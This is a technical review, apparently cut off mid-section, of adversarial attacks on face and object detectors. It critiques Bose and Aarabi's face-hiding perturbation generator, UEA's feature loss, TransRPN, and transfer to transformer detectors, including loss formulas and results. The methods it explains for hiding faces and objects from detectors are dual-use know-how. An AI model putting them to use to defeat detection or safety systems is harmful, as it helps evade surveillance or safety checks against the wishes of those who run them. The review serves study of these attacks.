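In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, Bose and Aarabi (2018) trained a perturbation generator against a frozen Faster R-CNN face detector. The detector found 597 of 600 faces in clean photographs and 3 after the attack. The training follows the general method for frozen networks, and the main difference is a loss that covers every box that might contain the face. The paper omits several details needed to judge the result, and its two most important formulas contain errors.

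### From a constraint to a penalty

Bose and Aarabi start from the problem that Carlini and Wagner set for classifiers, which is to find the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. For a face detector $f$, the wrong answer is "background":

$$\text{minimise}\ \ \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) = \text{background},\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first constraint has to hold for every proposal at once, and it is hard to optimise under directly because $f$ is a highly non-linear network. Bose and Aarabi therefore moved it into the objective as a penalty:

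$$\text{minimise}\ \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\, L_{\text{mis}}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Gradient descent can optimise this version, but a solution no longer has to hide the face from the detector. If removing the last few boxes would increase the first term by more than it reduces the second, the best solution leaves them in place. Bose and Aarabi then replaced $\delta$ with the output of a generator and optimised the generator's weights over many images.

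For $L_{\text{mis}}$ they used the Carlini-Wagner hinge, summed over the $N$ proposals:

$$L_{\text{mis}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ Z_i^{\text{face}} - Z_i^{\text{background}}\big)$$

Proposal $i$, with raw scores $Z_i$, adds its margin to the loss only while "face" is ahead.

### What the weight λ does

The constant $\lambda$ multiplies the fooling term, so raising it makes the attack stronger and more visible. Raising Baluja and Fischer's $\beta$ had the opposite effect because it multiplied the similarity term. Bose and Aarabi report that a very small $\lambda$, such as 0.0001, left the images almost unchanged and the faces detectable, while a large one, such as 10, produced easily visible changes. They chose the hinge because it worked over a wider range of $\lambda$ than alternatives such as the likelihood.

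A toy case suggests why. Suppose a single number $\delta$ describes the change to the image, there is one proposal with a margin of 3, and each unit of $\delta$ lowers that margin by 10. The loss is then

$$\delta^2 + \lambda \max(0,\ 3 - 10\delta)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the minimum is at $\delta = 0.05$. The margin is still 2.5, so the detector finds the face. With $\lambda = 0.06$, the minimum is at $\delta = 0.3$, where the margin reaches zero. Any larger $\lambda$ gives the same minimum, because past $\delta = 0.3$ the hinge is flat and only the size of the change affects the loss. Without the cutoff at zero, the best $\delta$ would be $5\lambda$ and would grow without limit as $\lambda$ increases.

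In this toy case, a $\lambda$ of 10 would do no harm. The visible perturbations Bose and Aarabi saw at that setting probably came from training. A large $\lambda$ makes the gradient steps large, so they can overshoot, and the generator has to use the same weights for easy and difficult faces.

Carlini and Wagner had found a related problem with cross-entropy, the worst of the seven objectives they compared. Its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A weight on the cross-entropy term that is large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large by the time the attack succeeds.

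The right $\lambda$ also depends on the number of proposals. If a hundred boxes all responded to the change as the one in the toy case does, a $\lambda$ of 0.0006 would be enough to remove them. A value tuned on one detector may therefore be wrong for another. Bose and Aarabi don't report the value they finally used.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The hinge above is the intended version. In the paper, the subtraction is the other way round, as $Z_i^{\text{background}} - Z_i^{\text{face}}$. The difference is easiest to see with three proposals:

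| Face score | Background score | Intended hinge | Hinge as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **3.5** | **1.5** |

Minimising the intended loss lowers the face scores of the first two boxes, the two that detect the face. The printed loss does not depend on their scores and falls as the third box's face score rises, so a generator that minimised it would help the detector.

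This is almost certainly a misprint. Bose and Aarabi write that they use the same loss as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they describe as requiring a function that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target class. With "background" as the target, only the intended version meets this condition.

The second error is in the training algorithm, in the step that keeps pixel values between −1 and 1. The printed formula is

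$$x' = \min(\max(x+\delta,\ 1),\ -1)$$

The inner part always returns at least 1, so the outer part always returns −1. Every altered image would be the same blank image, and no gradient would reach the generator. Swapping the two limits gives the intended step, $\max(\min(x+\delta, 1), -1)$, which leaves 0.3 unchanged and reduces 1.2 to 1. The range of −1 to 1 differs from the problem statement's 0 to 1 only by a change of scale.

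There are smaller slips too:

- The algorithm has a maximum number of steps per image but never increases the counter, so the limit has no effect.
- Its loop runs only while the perturbation is above a size threshold *and* some box still reads as a face. It therefore stops once the perturbation is small enough, even if the detector still finds the face.
- The background section gives FGSM with a minus sign, which would make the classifier more accurate, although the sentence after it describes the method correctly.

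These errors may not have been in the code that produced the results. But when Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) wanted to compare their own attack with this one in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, they found no published code ready for use and had to rebuild the method from the original paper's description.

### Choosing the boxes and staying on one image

Bose and Aarabi found that the face detector's many low-confidence proposals gave the generator a poor training signal, so they trained only on proposals with a face probability above 0.7. (The paper has "0.7%", another slip, but also describes it as a 70% threshold.)

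With two classes, the face probability depends only on the margin between the raw scores:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Z_i^{\text{face}} - Z_i^{\text{background}})}}$$

The three proposals in the table have probabilities of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.18. Only the first passes the filter, so the intended loss drops from 3.5 to 3. The hinge already excludes every box below 0.5, so the filter can only change the loss by removing boxes between 0.5 and 0.7.

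The filter is further evidence that the sign is a misprint. In any box that passes the filter, the face score is well above the background score, so the hinge as printed is zero. The generator would then minimise only the size of the perturbation, and would learn to leave the image unchanged.

Bose and Aarabi don't specify whether they filtered boxes by their scores on the clean image or the altered one. If they used the altered image, training no longer pushed a box's probability down once it fell below 0.7. Some faces might then end up just below 0.7, and a detector with a lower threshold would still find them.

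They trained on one image at a time, resized to 600 × 800 pixels, with up to 2,000 proposals. For each image they took several gradient steps before moving to the next, sometimes continuing until the loss stopped improving. They call these repeated steps crucial and credit them with smaller perturbations, but they give no figures for training without them.

This schedule falls between ordinary generator training and a per-image attack. Each step still updates weights that all images share, so fitting the current face closely could undo some of the fit to earlier ones. Training also takes more computation. At 40 steps per image, about what DAG needs, one pass over 10,000 photographs would take 400,000 forward and backward passes through the detector. Bose and Aarabi report neither the number of steps nor the number of training images, so it is impossible to calculate how many images an attacker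 would have to alter before the generator saved computation.

### Three faces left out of 600

The target detector had a VGG-16 backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Bose and Aarabi trained it for 14 epochs on WIDER FACE, a large face-detection dataset, and then froze it. They tested the attack on the cropped 300-W test set, which has 300 indoor and 300 outdoor photographs, and counted the faces detected at six confidence thresholds:

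| Confidence threshold | Faces detected, clean images | Faces detected, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 599 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 597 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 595 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 593 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 563 | 0 |

Lowering the detection threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 recovered only five more faces, so most scores had fallen below 0.5. On the clean images, the detector had found 563 of the faces with at least 99% confidence. Sampling error is small with 600 images, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 faces out of 600 runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

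The size of the perturbations is much less clear, because the penalty sets no limit on it and Bose and Aarabi report no average norm or similarity score for the altered images. They describe the changes as largely imperceptible and show a few examples. They also don't report whether the detector drew false boxes elsewhere in the altered images.

They then compressed the altered images as JPEGs, which has been proposed as a defence because it discards fine detail. At a quality setting of 75, the share of faces detected rose from 0.5% (3 faces) to 5% (about 30). At very low quality, the detector found most of the faces again. The attack therefore still works fairly well after ordinary compression, though this too depends on the size of the perturbations, since larger ones are generally harder to remove.

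### Which images trained the generator?

The main claim for an amortised attack is that it works on images not used to train it. Bose and Aarabi make this claim in their abstract and conclusion, but they never identify the generator's training images. They mention WIDER FACE only as the detector's training set. By contrast, *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) states that both the detector and the patch were trained on the WIDER FACE training images and that the validation images were reserved for testing.

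There are three plausible readings:

- The generator trained on WIDER FACE. The result would then show transfer to new images and to a new dataset.
- It trained on the photographs that the organisers of 300-W supply for training. The result would show transfer to new images of a similar kind.
- It trained on the 600 test photographs themselves. The result would then say nothing about new images.

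Li and colleagues write that the original generator was "trained and tested both on a same dataset 300-W", which favours the second or third reading but doesn't show which of the two is correct.

The paper's description of its test set is also confusing. Bose and Aarabi describe it as re-annotated images from five older collections, including LFPW, AFW and HELEN. iBUG's *300 Faces In-the-Wild Challenge (300-W), ICCV 2013* (2013), written by the dataset's owners, places those three collections in the training material and describes the 600 test photographs as newly collected. The page for the cropped version, iBUG's *300 Faces In-The-Wild Challenge (300-W), IMAVIS 2014* (2014), also describes the test images as new. Bose and Aarabi's count of 600 matches the real test set, so they most likely tested on the right images and described them wrongly, but they could also have mixed up the two sets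 in the experiment itself.

The authors repeatedly claim generalisation, so they probably didn't knowingly train on the test images. It is reasonable to treat the 0.5% as a result on unseen images, though the paper doesn't establish that it is.

### The timing comparison

Bose and Aarabi measured the time to attack 1,000 images on one graphics card. Their generator took 1.21 seconds, not counting its training, while FGSM took 2.21 seconds and the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 6,300 seconds.

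The FGSM figure is hard to reconcile with the face detector, because it allows only 2.2 milliseconds per image for a forward and a backward pass, while the forward pass alone took Ren and colleagues about 200 milliseconds. Newer hardware would narrow this 90-fold difference but could hardly close it. Bose and Aarabi may have timed the attacks on a smaller network or on smaller images, but they don't specify the network or the image size they used for timing.

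The order of the three methods is still believable, since the generator can be much smaller than the detector. The advantage over FGSM could be much larger than 1.8 times against the real detector, but the figures don't measure it.

### Missing strength comparison

The comparison with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner covers only time. Bose and Aarabi don't report how many faces either method hid or how large its perturbations were, and they don't test DAG, the per-image attack designed for object detectors. The amortisation gap is therefore unknown. A generator that leaves only 3 of 600 faces detected is strong, but a per-image attack might hide all 600 with a much fainter pattern.

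Li and colleagues provide the only direct comparison. They rebuilt the generator and ran it against a Faster R-CNN face detector with a VGG-16 backbone, alongside a version of DAG that they had adapted to faces. Their goal was to spoil photographs as raw material for face-swapping software, which collects faces automatically, so they used a measure called data utility quality (DUQ):

$$\text{DUQ} = \frac{\text{true detections} - \text{false detections}}{\text{real faces}}$$

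A perfect detector scores 1, and a successful attack lowers the score. They measured visible damage with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

| Test images | DUQ, clean | DUQ, generator | SSIM, generator | DUQ, DAG | SSIM, DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIDER FACE (909 images) | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.92 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| 300-W (600 images) | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
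| UMDFaces (500 images) | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.92 | −0.18 | 1.00 |

DAG impaired detection more than the generator did on all three datasets, and it changed the images less. Li and colleagues also saw clear skin artefacts in the generator's images, whereas Bose and Aarabi had described their changes as largely imperceptible. These results are consistent with an amortisation gap.

However, it is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because Li and colleagues had to choose settings that the paper leaves out, including $\lambda$, and were testing the generator as a competitor to their own method. They also don't say whether they trained one generator for all three datasets or a new one for each, so the table doesn't resolve the question of unseen images.

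DUQ also makes it hard to tell how many faces the generator hid. A score of 0.06 could mean that the detector found 6% of the faces and drew no false boxes, or that it found 42% and drew 36 false boxes for every 100 faces. The second case is plausible because the clean score of 0.64 implies 36 false boxes per 100 faces if the detector found every face. The rebuilt generator clearly worked, but its score doesn't confirm the 0.5%.

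Li and colleagues' per-image attack reached a DUQ of −9.07 on 300-W, with an SSIM of 0.98. Comparing this score with the generator's is unfair because DUQ counts both hidden faces and false boxes. Li and colleagues' loss encourages both, whereas Bose and Aarabi never tried to create false boxes. The per-image attack was also slow, averaging 4.69 seconds per image.

### Crowds and cropped faces

Each photograph in the cropped test set shows a single face that fills much of the frame, which is an easy case for an attack. In *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017) built synthetic images with different numbers of faces and attacked a one-stage detector with two per-image methods, iterated FGSM and DeepFool. Both methods removed the face from every single-face image. When 81 faces were packed closely in a grid, they removed only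 18.3% and 11.0% of the faces, respectively.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to interference between the patterns that hide neighbouring faces, because the detector's score for a face depends mostly on nearby pixels. With 16 faces, DeepFool removed 67.5% at the closest spacing and 99.7% when the faces were twice as far apart. The iterated FGSM, which changes more of the image, improved only from 34% to 37.5% with the same change, and to 38.9% at twice that spacing.

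A generator trained on cropped faces might do worse still in a crowd, because its training images would not have included neighbouring faces. The rebuilt generator lowered the DUQ on WIDER FACE images from 0.81 to 0.17, but Li and colleagues had removed small, heavily hidden and unusually turned faces from that set. An attacker therefore can't predict from either experiment how well the generator would work on a photograph of a stadium crowd.

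### A privacy filter for one detector

The university presented the work as a step towards a privacy filter for photographs. U of T Engineering (2018) wrote in its announcement, *privacy filter disables facial recognition systems*, that two networks had trained against each other and that one had become an "increasingly robust" face detector. In the paper, however, Bose and Aarabi trained the detector only on clean images and kept its weights fixed. They did not report a generator that could beat a detector trained to resist it, which would be a much stronger result.

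The announcement also claims that the filter disrupts image search, emotion estimation and any other face-based analysis, but Bose and Aarabi tested only detection. The claim could be true of a system that first locates faces with this detector, because the later stages would have no face to work on. The announcement's example of the generator adjusting the corners of the eyes is also untested, since they never measured whether the changes fell on the face.

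Bose and Aarabi tested their generator only on the detector they had trained it against. For a privacy filter, this is the most important omission, because someone uploading a photograph doesn't know which detector will process it.

Later per-image attacks give some idea of what to expect. In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), a successor to the 2019 paper of the same name, Zhu, Li and colleagues attacked five face detectors with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They measured detection performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect detector. On the detector used to compute the perturbations, the attack that transferred best to other detectors reduced F1 from 94.0–98.7% to at most 5.0%.

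This attack took an average of 7.47 seconds per video frame, the kind of delay a generator is meant to avoid. Zhu and colleagues instead computed a perturbation for one frame, moved it with the estimated motion of the pixels in the following frames, and computed a new one after a set interval. This reduced the time to 0.27 seconds per frame, but the average F1 under attack rose from 5.5% to 34.5%. Reusing the first frame's perturbation without moving it gave an average F1 of 39.9%. They did not compare either method with a perturbation generator.

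Generators are still used to protect photographs of faces, though not always against detectors. *Segue* (2023) describes one that makes photographs less useful for training face-recognition systems. The generator can be trained on a dataset with 10 people and then applied to one with 50, whereas most earlier methods had to compute new perturbations for each dataset.

The transfer of Zhu and colleagues' perturbations to other detectors depended heavily on the backbone. Three of their five detectors used VGG-16, and perturbations computed on any one of these reduced the F1 of the other two to 20.9% or less. Under the same perturbations, the two detectors with smaller, different backbones kept an F1 of 66.9% to 77.3%. Perturbations computed on these smaller detectors had almost no effect on the VGG-16 detectors, whose F1 stayed above 96%. Zhu and colleagues aimed their attack at the backbone's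 internal features instead of the final face scores, partly because many detectors share a backbone even when they otherwise differ in design.

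## Attacking the features that different object detectors share

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) attacked the backbone features of general object detectors several years before Zhu and colleagues did the same to face detectors. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, they trained a perturbation generator, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), against a frozen Faster R-CNN and then tested it on SSD300, a one-stage detector not used in training. UEA greatly reduced the mAP of both detectors, whereas DAG, the per-image attack on proposals, barely affected SSD300. But both detectors used VGG-16 as their backbone, which makes it harder to tell how well UEA would transfer to a detector less similar to Faster R-CNN.

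### Why an attack on class scores transfers badly

A detector computes its class scores in its head, the layers that turn backbone features into boxes and labels. The gradient of a class loss passes back through the head before it reaches the backbone, so it points towards the feature changes that most affect that head. Another detector's head has different weights and may hardly respond to the same changes.

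Suppose two detectors share a backbone that describes an object with two features, both equal to 4. Detector A uses the first feature as its score, detector B uses the second, and each reports the object if its score is above 2. The attacker can move the pair of features by a Euclidean distance of up to 4. An attack on A's score alone lowers the first feature to 0 but leaves B's score at 4, so B still reports the object. If the attacker instead pulls both features towards 1, they end up at about 1.2, and both detectors miss the object. Real detector heads use thousands of features and rely on some of the same ones, so an attack on one detector's class scores usually transfers a little to another.

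Detectors can also differ in design. DAG's loss sums over proposals, which SSD doesn't use, so a perturbation that makes Faster R-CNN mislabel its proposals may barely change SSD's anchor scores.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, provide the clearest test of the two kinds of loss. They computed per-image perturbations on the proposal network of a Faster R-CNN, with an L-infinity budget of 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and at most 20 gradient steps. One loss lowered the confidence scores of correct proposals. The other, a feature loss, lowered the cosine similarity between the features of the clean image, $f_k$, and those of the altered image, $f'_k$, averaged over three layers:

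$$L_{\text{cos}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{f_k^\top f'_k}{\|f_k\|\,\|f'_k\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two sets of features have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues then ran other detectors on 1,000 altered COCO images. With a VGG-16 surrogate, the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was:

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
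|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Features | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Either loss alone disabled the Faster R-CNN that shared the surrogate's backbone. On the other three detectors, the confidence loss reduced mAP by 15% to 38%, and the feature loss reduced it by at least 85%. Combining the two losses transferred worse than using the feature loss alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the confidence loss overfits to the surrogate's architecture and diverts part of the gradient from the features.

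### The four losses in UEA

UEA takes the architecture of its generator and discriminator from AdvGAN. In Wei and colleagues' notation, however, the generator outputs a whole altered image, $x' = G_\phi(x)$, instead of a perturbation to add to the original. They train it on a sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,L_{2} + L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{feat}}$$

**The GAN loss** is the same as in AdvGAN. Wei and colleagues call their GAN conditional because the generator takes an image as input rather than random noise.

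**The L2 loss** is the average distance $\|x - x'\|_2$. It is a plain penalty, without AdvGAN's hinge or GAP's scaling step, so it sets no limit on the size of the perturbation.

**The class loss** comes from DAG. For every proposal with a score of at least 0.7, Wei and colleagues choose a random wrong class and compare its raw score with that of the right class:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[Z_n^{\text{right}} - Z_n^{\text{wrong}}\big]$$

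DAG removes a proposal from the sum once the detector misclassifies it. This formula has no such cutoff, so the generator can reduce the loss by pushing easy proposals further than necessary. Moving one proposal's difference from −5 to −8 lowers the loss as much as moving another's from 3 to 0, although only the second change brings a proposal to the point of being misclassified. The paper also defines the features behind these scores as those of the clean image, but then the loss would not depend on the generator, so Wei and colleagues must have used the altered image.

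**The feature loss** does not involve classes. It pulls the backbone's features towards a fixed random map, mostly in the regions where the detector finds objects:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{m=1}^{2} \gamma_m \,\big\|A_m \circ \big(F_m(x') - R_m\big)\big\|_2$$

$F_m(x')$ is the output of one layer of VGG-16, $R_m$ is the random map, $A_m$ holds a weight for each position, and $\circ$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Wei and colleagues attack two layers in the middle of the backbone, conv3-3 and conv4-2, with $\gamma_m$ set to 0.0001 and 0.0002.

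### From proposal scores to pixel weights

The weights $A_m$ come from Faster R-CNN's own proposals:

1. Take the 300 proposals with the highest scores.
2. For each pixel, add up the scores of all the proposals that cover it.
3. Divide the sum by the total number of proposals, 300.
4. Map the resulting weights onto the coarser grid of each feature layer.

If 150 proposals with an average score of 0.6 cover a pixel on a large dog, the pixel's weight is 150 × 0.6 / 300 = 0.3. If only five proposals cover a pixel on a small bird, the pixel's weight is 0.015, even with an average score of 0.9. The weight depends on how many boxes overlap at the pixel because the total score is divided by 300 rather than by the number of proposals covering the pixel. The feature loss may therefore do little to hide small objects, but Wei and colleagues don't report results by object size.

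They expected the weighting to also make the perturbations harder to see, because fewer pixels would change. However, a table in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) shows that UEA alters 96% of pixels and DAG 49%. The weights apply only to the feature loss, so the other losses can still change the background.

### Why the features move towards a random map

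The map $R_m$ is random, so it contains no arrangement of features that a head would detect as an object. Wei and colleagues fix it before training. They note that other maps would also work as long as they differ from the image's features, but they don't explain why the map has to stay fixed.

One likely reason is that a new map at every step would give the generator conflicting targets. If the target for one feature were 0 half the time and 2 the other half, a generator trained to minimise squared distance would settle on 1. Over the whole map, it would learn a flat average, and its gradients would be noisier during training.

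Moving the features towards a fixed map gives all images the same destination, which should suit a generator that produces every perturbation with the same weights. If the attacker instead pushed the features away from their clean values, as TransRPN does, the generator would have to find a suitable direction for every image. The loss for a fixed map also has a minimum of zero, reached when the features match the map. If the attacker maximised the distance from the clean features, the generator could keep lowering its loss on images whose objects it had already hidden.

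### Results on PASCAL VOC 2007

Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and tested it on the 4,952 test images. Unlike Bose and Aarabi's experiment, this one clearly measures transfer to new images, though from the same dataset. The mAP and the time to alter each image were:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
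| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |

The two attacks did equally well against Faster R-CNN, which supplied the gradients for both. Against SSD300, UEA lowered the mAP by 0.48 and DAG by only 0.04. Wei and colleagues also show five images in which Faster R-CNN found nothing after UEA, whereas after DAG it found nothing in two and mislabelled the objects in the other three. They attribute this to UEA's damage to the features, which left the proposal network unable to produce usable proposals.

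The time per image differs by a factor of 930, not counting the generator's training. Yahn and colleagues instead list 0.17 seconds for UEA and 7.99 seconds for DAG, a factor of 47. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which UEA took at most 0.05 seconds and DAG took at least a minute.

Training took fairly little computation. Wei and colleagues got their best weights after six passes over the training set, or about 30,000 images in total. DAG, which averages 41 rounds per image, would run the detector as many times on about 730 images. This comparison leaves out the computation for the generator and the discriminator, but UEA probably saved enough computation to make up for its training well before the end of the test set.

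UEA, the amortised attack, matched DAG's score on Faster R-CNN but appears to have needed a far more visible perturbation. Wei and colleagues call UEA's changes imperceptible and show four examples. In Yahn and colleagues' table, however, which draws partly on earlier papers, UEA's largest change to any colour value is 0.343 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 87 of 255 steps, while DAG's is 0.024, or about 6 steps. UEA's images have an SSIM of 0.652 with the originals, compared with 0.999 for DAG's.

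Perturbation size also complicates the comparison with TransRPN. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with the same versions of the two detectors, their per-image attack lowered Faster R-CNN to 0.04 and SSD300 to 0.26. UEA did slightly better on SSD300, lowering it to 0.20, and needs no gradient steps for new images. But Li and colleagues normally changed each colour value by at most 15. If they kept to that limit here, UEA's small advantage may come from its larger perturbations.

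### The ablation and the video test

Wei and colleagues tested which loss was responsible for the transfer by comparing the full method with a version that lacked the feature loss. Both versions worked similarly well against Faster R-CNN, but the full method had a much stronger effect on SSD300, where the reduced version had only a limited effect. They show this in a chart of individual classes and give no overall mAP for the reduced version.

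UEA's feature loss was not tested on its own. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a confidence loss to a feature loss made transfer worse, so UEA's class loss may have reduced its effect on SSD300. This is uncertain because Li and colleagues, unlike UEA, optimised each image separately, and they used a different feature loss.

Wei and colleagues also tested their attack on ImageNet VID, a video dataset with 30 object classes. They trained both detectors on its training videos and ran them on every frame of the altered test videos. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 0.43 to 0.03, and SSD300's fell from 0.50 to 0.06. SSD300 kept 12% of its clean mAP, compared with 29% on PASCAL VOC. Wei and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a new generator on video frames, so it is unclear whether this result also shows transfer to a new dataset.

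They argue that the attack would also defeat detectors that process only key frames and carry the boxes over to the frames between, but they did not test any. They report that the video attack takes 0.3 seconds, which is per frame according to their description of the measure. At that rate, the attack is 30 times slower than on still images and too slow for live video at 25 frames per second. The figure also contradicts their estimate that 100 frames would take one second.

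### How much the shared backbone explains

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish cross-backbone transfer, where the target differs only in its backbone, from cross-model transfer, where the target uses a different detection algorithm. UEA was tested on cross-model transfer. Faster R-CNN and SSD300 have different heads, but both contain the VGG-16 layers that the loss acts on. Wei and colleagues expected UEA to work on many other detectors because most have a feature network, but they tested no other backbone. If both copies of VGG-16 started from the same pretrained weights, as is common, even their individual features may have been similar.

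Li and colleagues made this objection and tested their own attack across backbones. The following mAPs are for their feature loss, again on COCO:

| Surrogate's backbone | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The VGG-16 row partly supports the shared-backbone explanation, because SSD kept 15% of its clean mAP when it shared the surrogate's backbone and 38% when it used a different one. But the attack worked well without a shared backbone too, most clearly on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50.

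The ResNet-50 row is harder to explain this way. The SSD that shared the surrogate's backbone kept 74% of its mAP, while the Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 kept only 13%. A shared backbone architecture was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong transfer. The type of detector mattered more in this row, perhaps because the same backbone architecture learns different features in a Faster R-CNN than in an SSD.

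Perturbations computed on a VGG-16 surrogate also transferred to SSD and YOLO better than those computed on ResNet surrogates. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections in a ResNet may produce gradients that generalise less well. Wei and colleagues used VGG-16 for both the surrogate and the target when they tested UEA, so the conditions may have been unusually favourable, and a generator trained through a ResNet might do much worse.

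Li and colleagues also object to UEA's fixed output size. A generator that outputs 300 × 300 pixel images cannot directly attack a detector that takes 512 × 512 pixels, while their own method alters an image at its original size. This is inconvenient, but perhaps not a basic limit of generators. A network made only of convolutions can process images of other sizes because it applies the same filters at every position, although it may work less well when objects are larger or smaller than those in its training images. The attacker could also resize the generator's output. When Li and colleagues shrank their own altered images to as little as 75% of their size and padded the edges, detection recovered only slightly. UEA's perturbations would need a separate test to show whether they also survive resizing.

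### Transfer to and from transformer detectors

Transformer detectors such as DETR lack some of the parts that earlier attacks targeted, but many still begin with a convolutional backbone, which an attacker could target with a feature loss. The tests from 2024 to 2026 described here all appear to use per-image attacks, so they show what a perturbation generator would have to overcome but don't measure how well one would perform.

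Yahn and colleagues compiled results for attacks computed on a surrogate Faster R-CNN. UEA lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 0.421 on clean images to 0.285, and DAG lowered it to 0.286. Both lowered the mAP of a detector with the transformer backbone Swin-L from 0.568 to 0.507. These COCO scores average over IoU thresholds, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' scores. UEA did not show the large advantage over DAG that it had on SSD300.

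This is not a direct test of Wei and colleagues' generator. The table lists 50 iterations per image for UEA, which a generator would not need, so the experiment probably used its losses in a per-image attack. The L-infinity budget was only 0.063, far below the changes that the same paper lists for the original method. Yahn and colleagues took these results from another paper, whose clean scores may have differed slightly.

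The transformers themselves were not especially robust. Yahn and colleagues' own attack, AFOG, lowered DETR to 0.041 and the Swin-L detector to 0.073 in ten iterations, with direct access to the target and half that budget. Most of the difficulty therefore came from transferring attacks between detectors.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports much better transfer. Its perturbations, computed on the convolutional detector YOLOv8x, succeeded 73.6% of the time against Swin Transformer and 80.4% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 16.2% for DAG. But success rates are not comparable with falls in mAP, and the paper's other results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. It reports that DAG was more successful against one-stage detectors than against two-stage ones, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. At most, the paper shows that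 perturbations computed on convolutional detectors do not always transfer poorly to transformers.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the opposite direction by computing attacks on DETR's class predictions. They measured a transfer rate, the target's loss of average precision divided by the surrogate's. On COCO, PGD reduced the average precision of DETR with ResNet-50 from 0.420 to 0.095. The transfer rate to three other versions of DETR was 106% to 109%, so these versions lost slightly more than the surrogate. For a Faster R-CNN, the rate was 54.8%, a loss of about 0.18. This Faster R-CNN also had a ResNet-50 backbone, while two of the three DETR versions had the deeper ResNet-101. Sharing the rest of the design mattered more here than sharing the backbone, as one would expect of an attack on class scores.

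Faster R-CNN's score fell substantially, although Nazeri and colleagues call the transfer limited, and on the driving dataset KITTI most of the transfer rates were above 75%. FGSM's rate from the same DETR was 66.9%, mainly because it did so little damage to the surrogate. It lowered the surrogate's score by only 0.127 and Faster R-CNN's by about 0.085, less than half as much as PGD did, so the higher rate is weak support for their conclusion that FGSM transfers best between the two designs. An attack they designed around DETR's intermediate losses had a rate of only 43.5% to Faster R-CNN.

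*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) computes its loss inside the transformer. DETR's encoder updates the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions, and the weights are called attention. The attack pushes the scores that determine these weights towards a fixed target at the positions of detected objects. In one version, all the scores become equal, so every object position receives the same average of the whole image. Like UEA's feature loss, this objective does not use the detector's final outputs.

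Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer between DETR and DINO, a later detector whose encoder reads from a few selected positions instead of all of them. Perturbations computed on DETR lowered DINO's mAP from 0.492 to 0.122, while AFOG's lowered it to 0.178. In the other direction, DETR's mAP fell from 0.421 to 0.124, compared with 0.132 for AFOG. Attacking attention therefore helped noticeably in the transfer from DETR to DINO, but very little from DINO to DETR. Both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone, and the gradients passed through it to reach the image. As with UEA, some of the transfer may therefore come from the shared backbone, and they did not test a pair with different backbones.

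## Generators tested on new datasets, tasks and models

Wei and colleagues call UEA transferable because it worked on a second detector. Bose and Aarabi claim that their generator generalises because it worked on photographs outside its training set. These are different properties, but papers on perturbation generators often use one name for both. The difference matters most when an attacker trains a generator on an image classifier and then uses it against an object detector, because the dataset, the task and the network all change at once.

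### Four things that can change

Training looks for generator weights $\phi$ that lower the average fooling loss on images from some source $P$, with gradients from a frozen network $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f(x + G_\phi(x))\big)\Big]$$

A test can differ from training in four ways:

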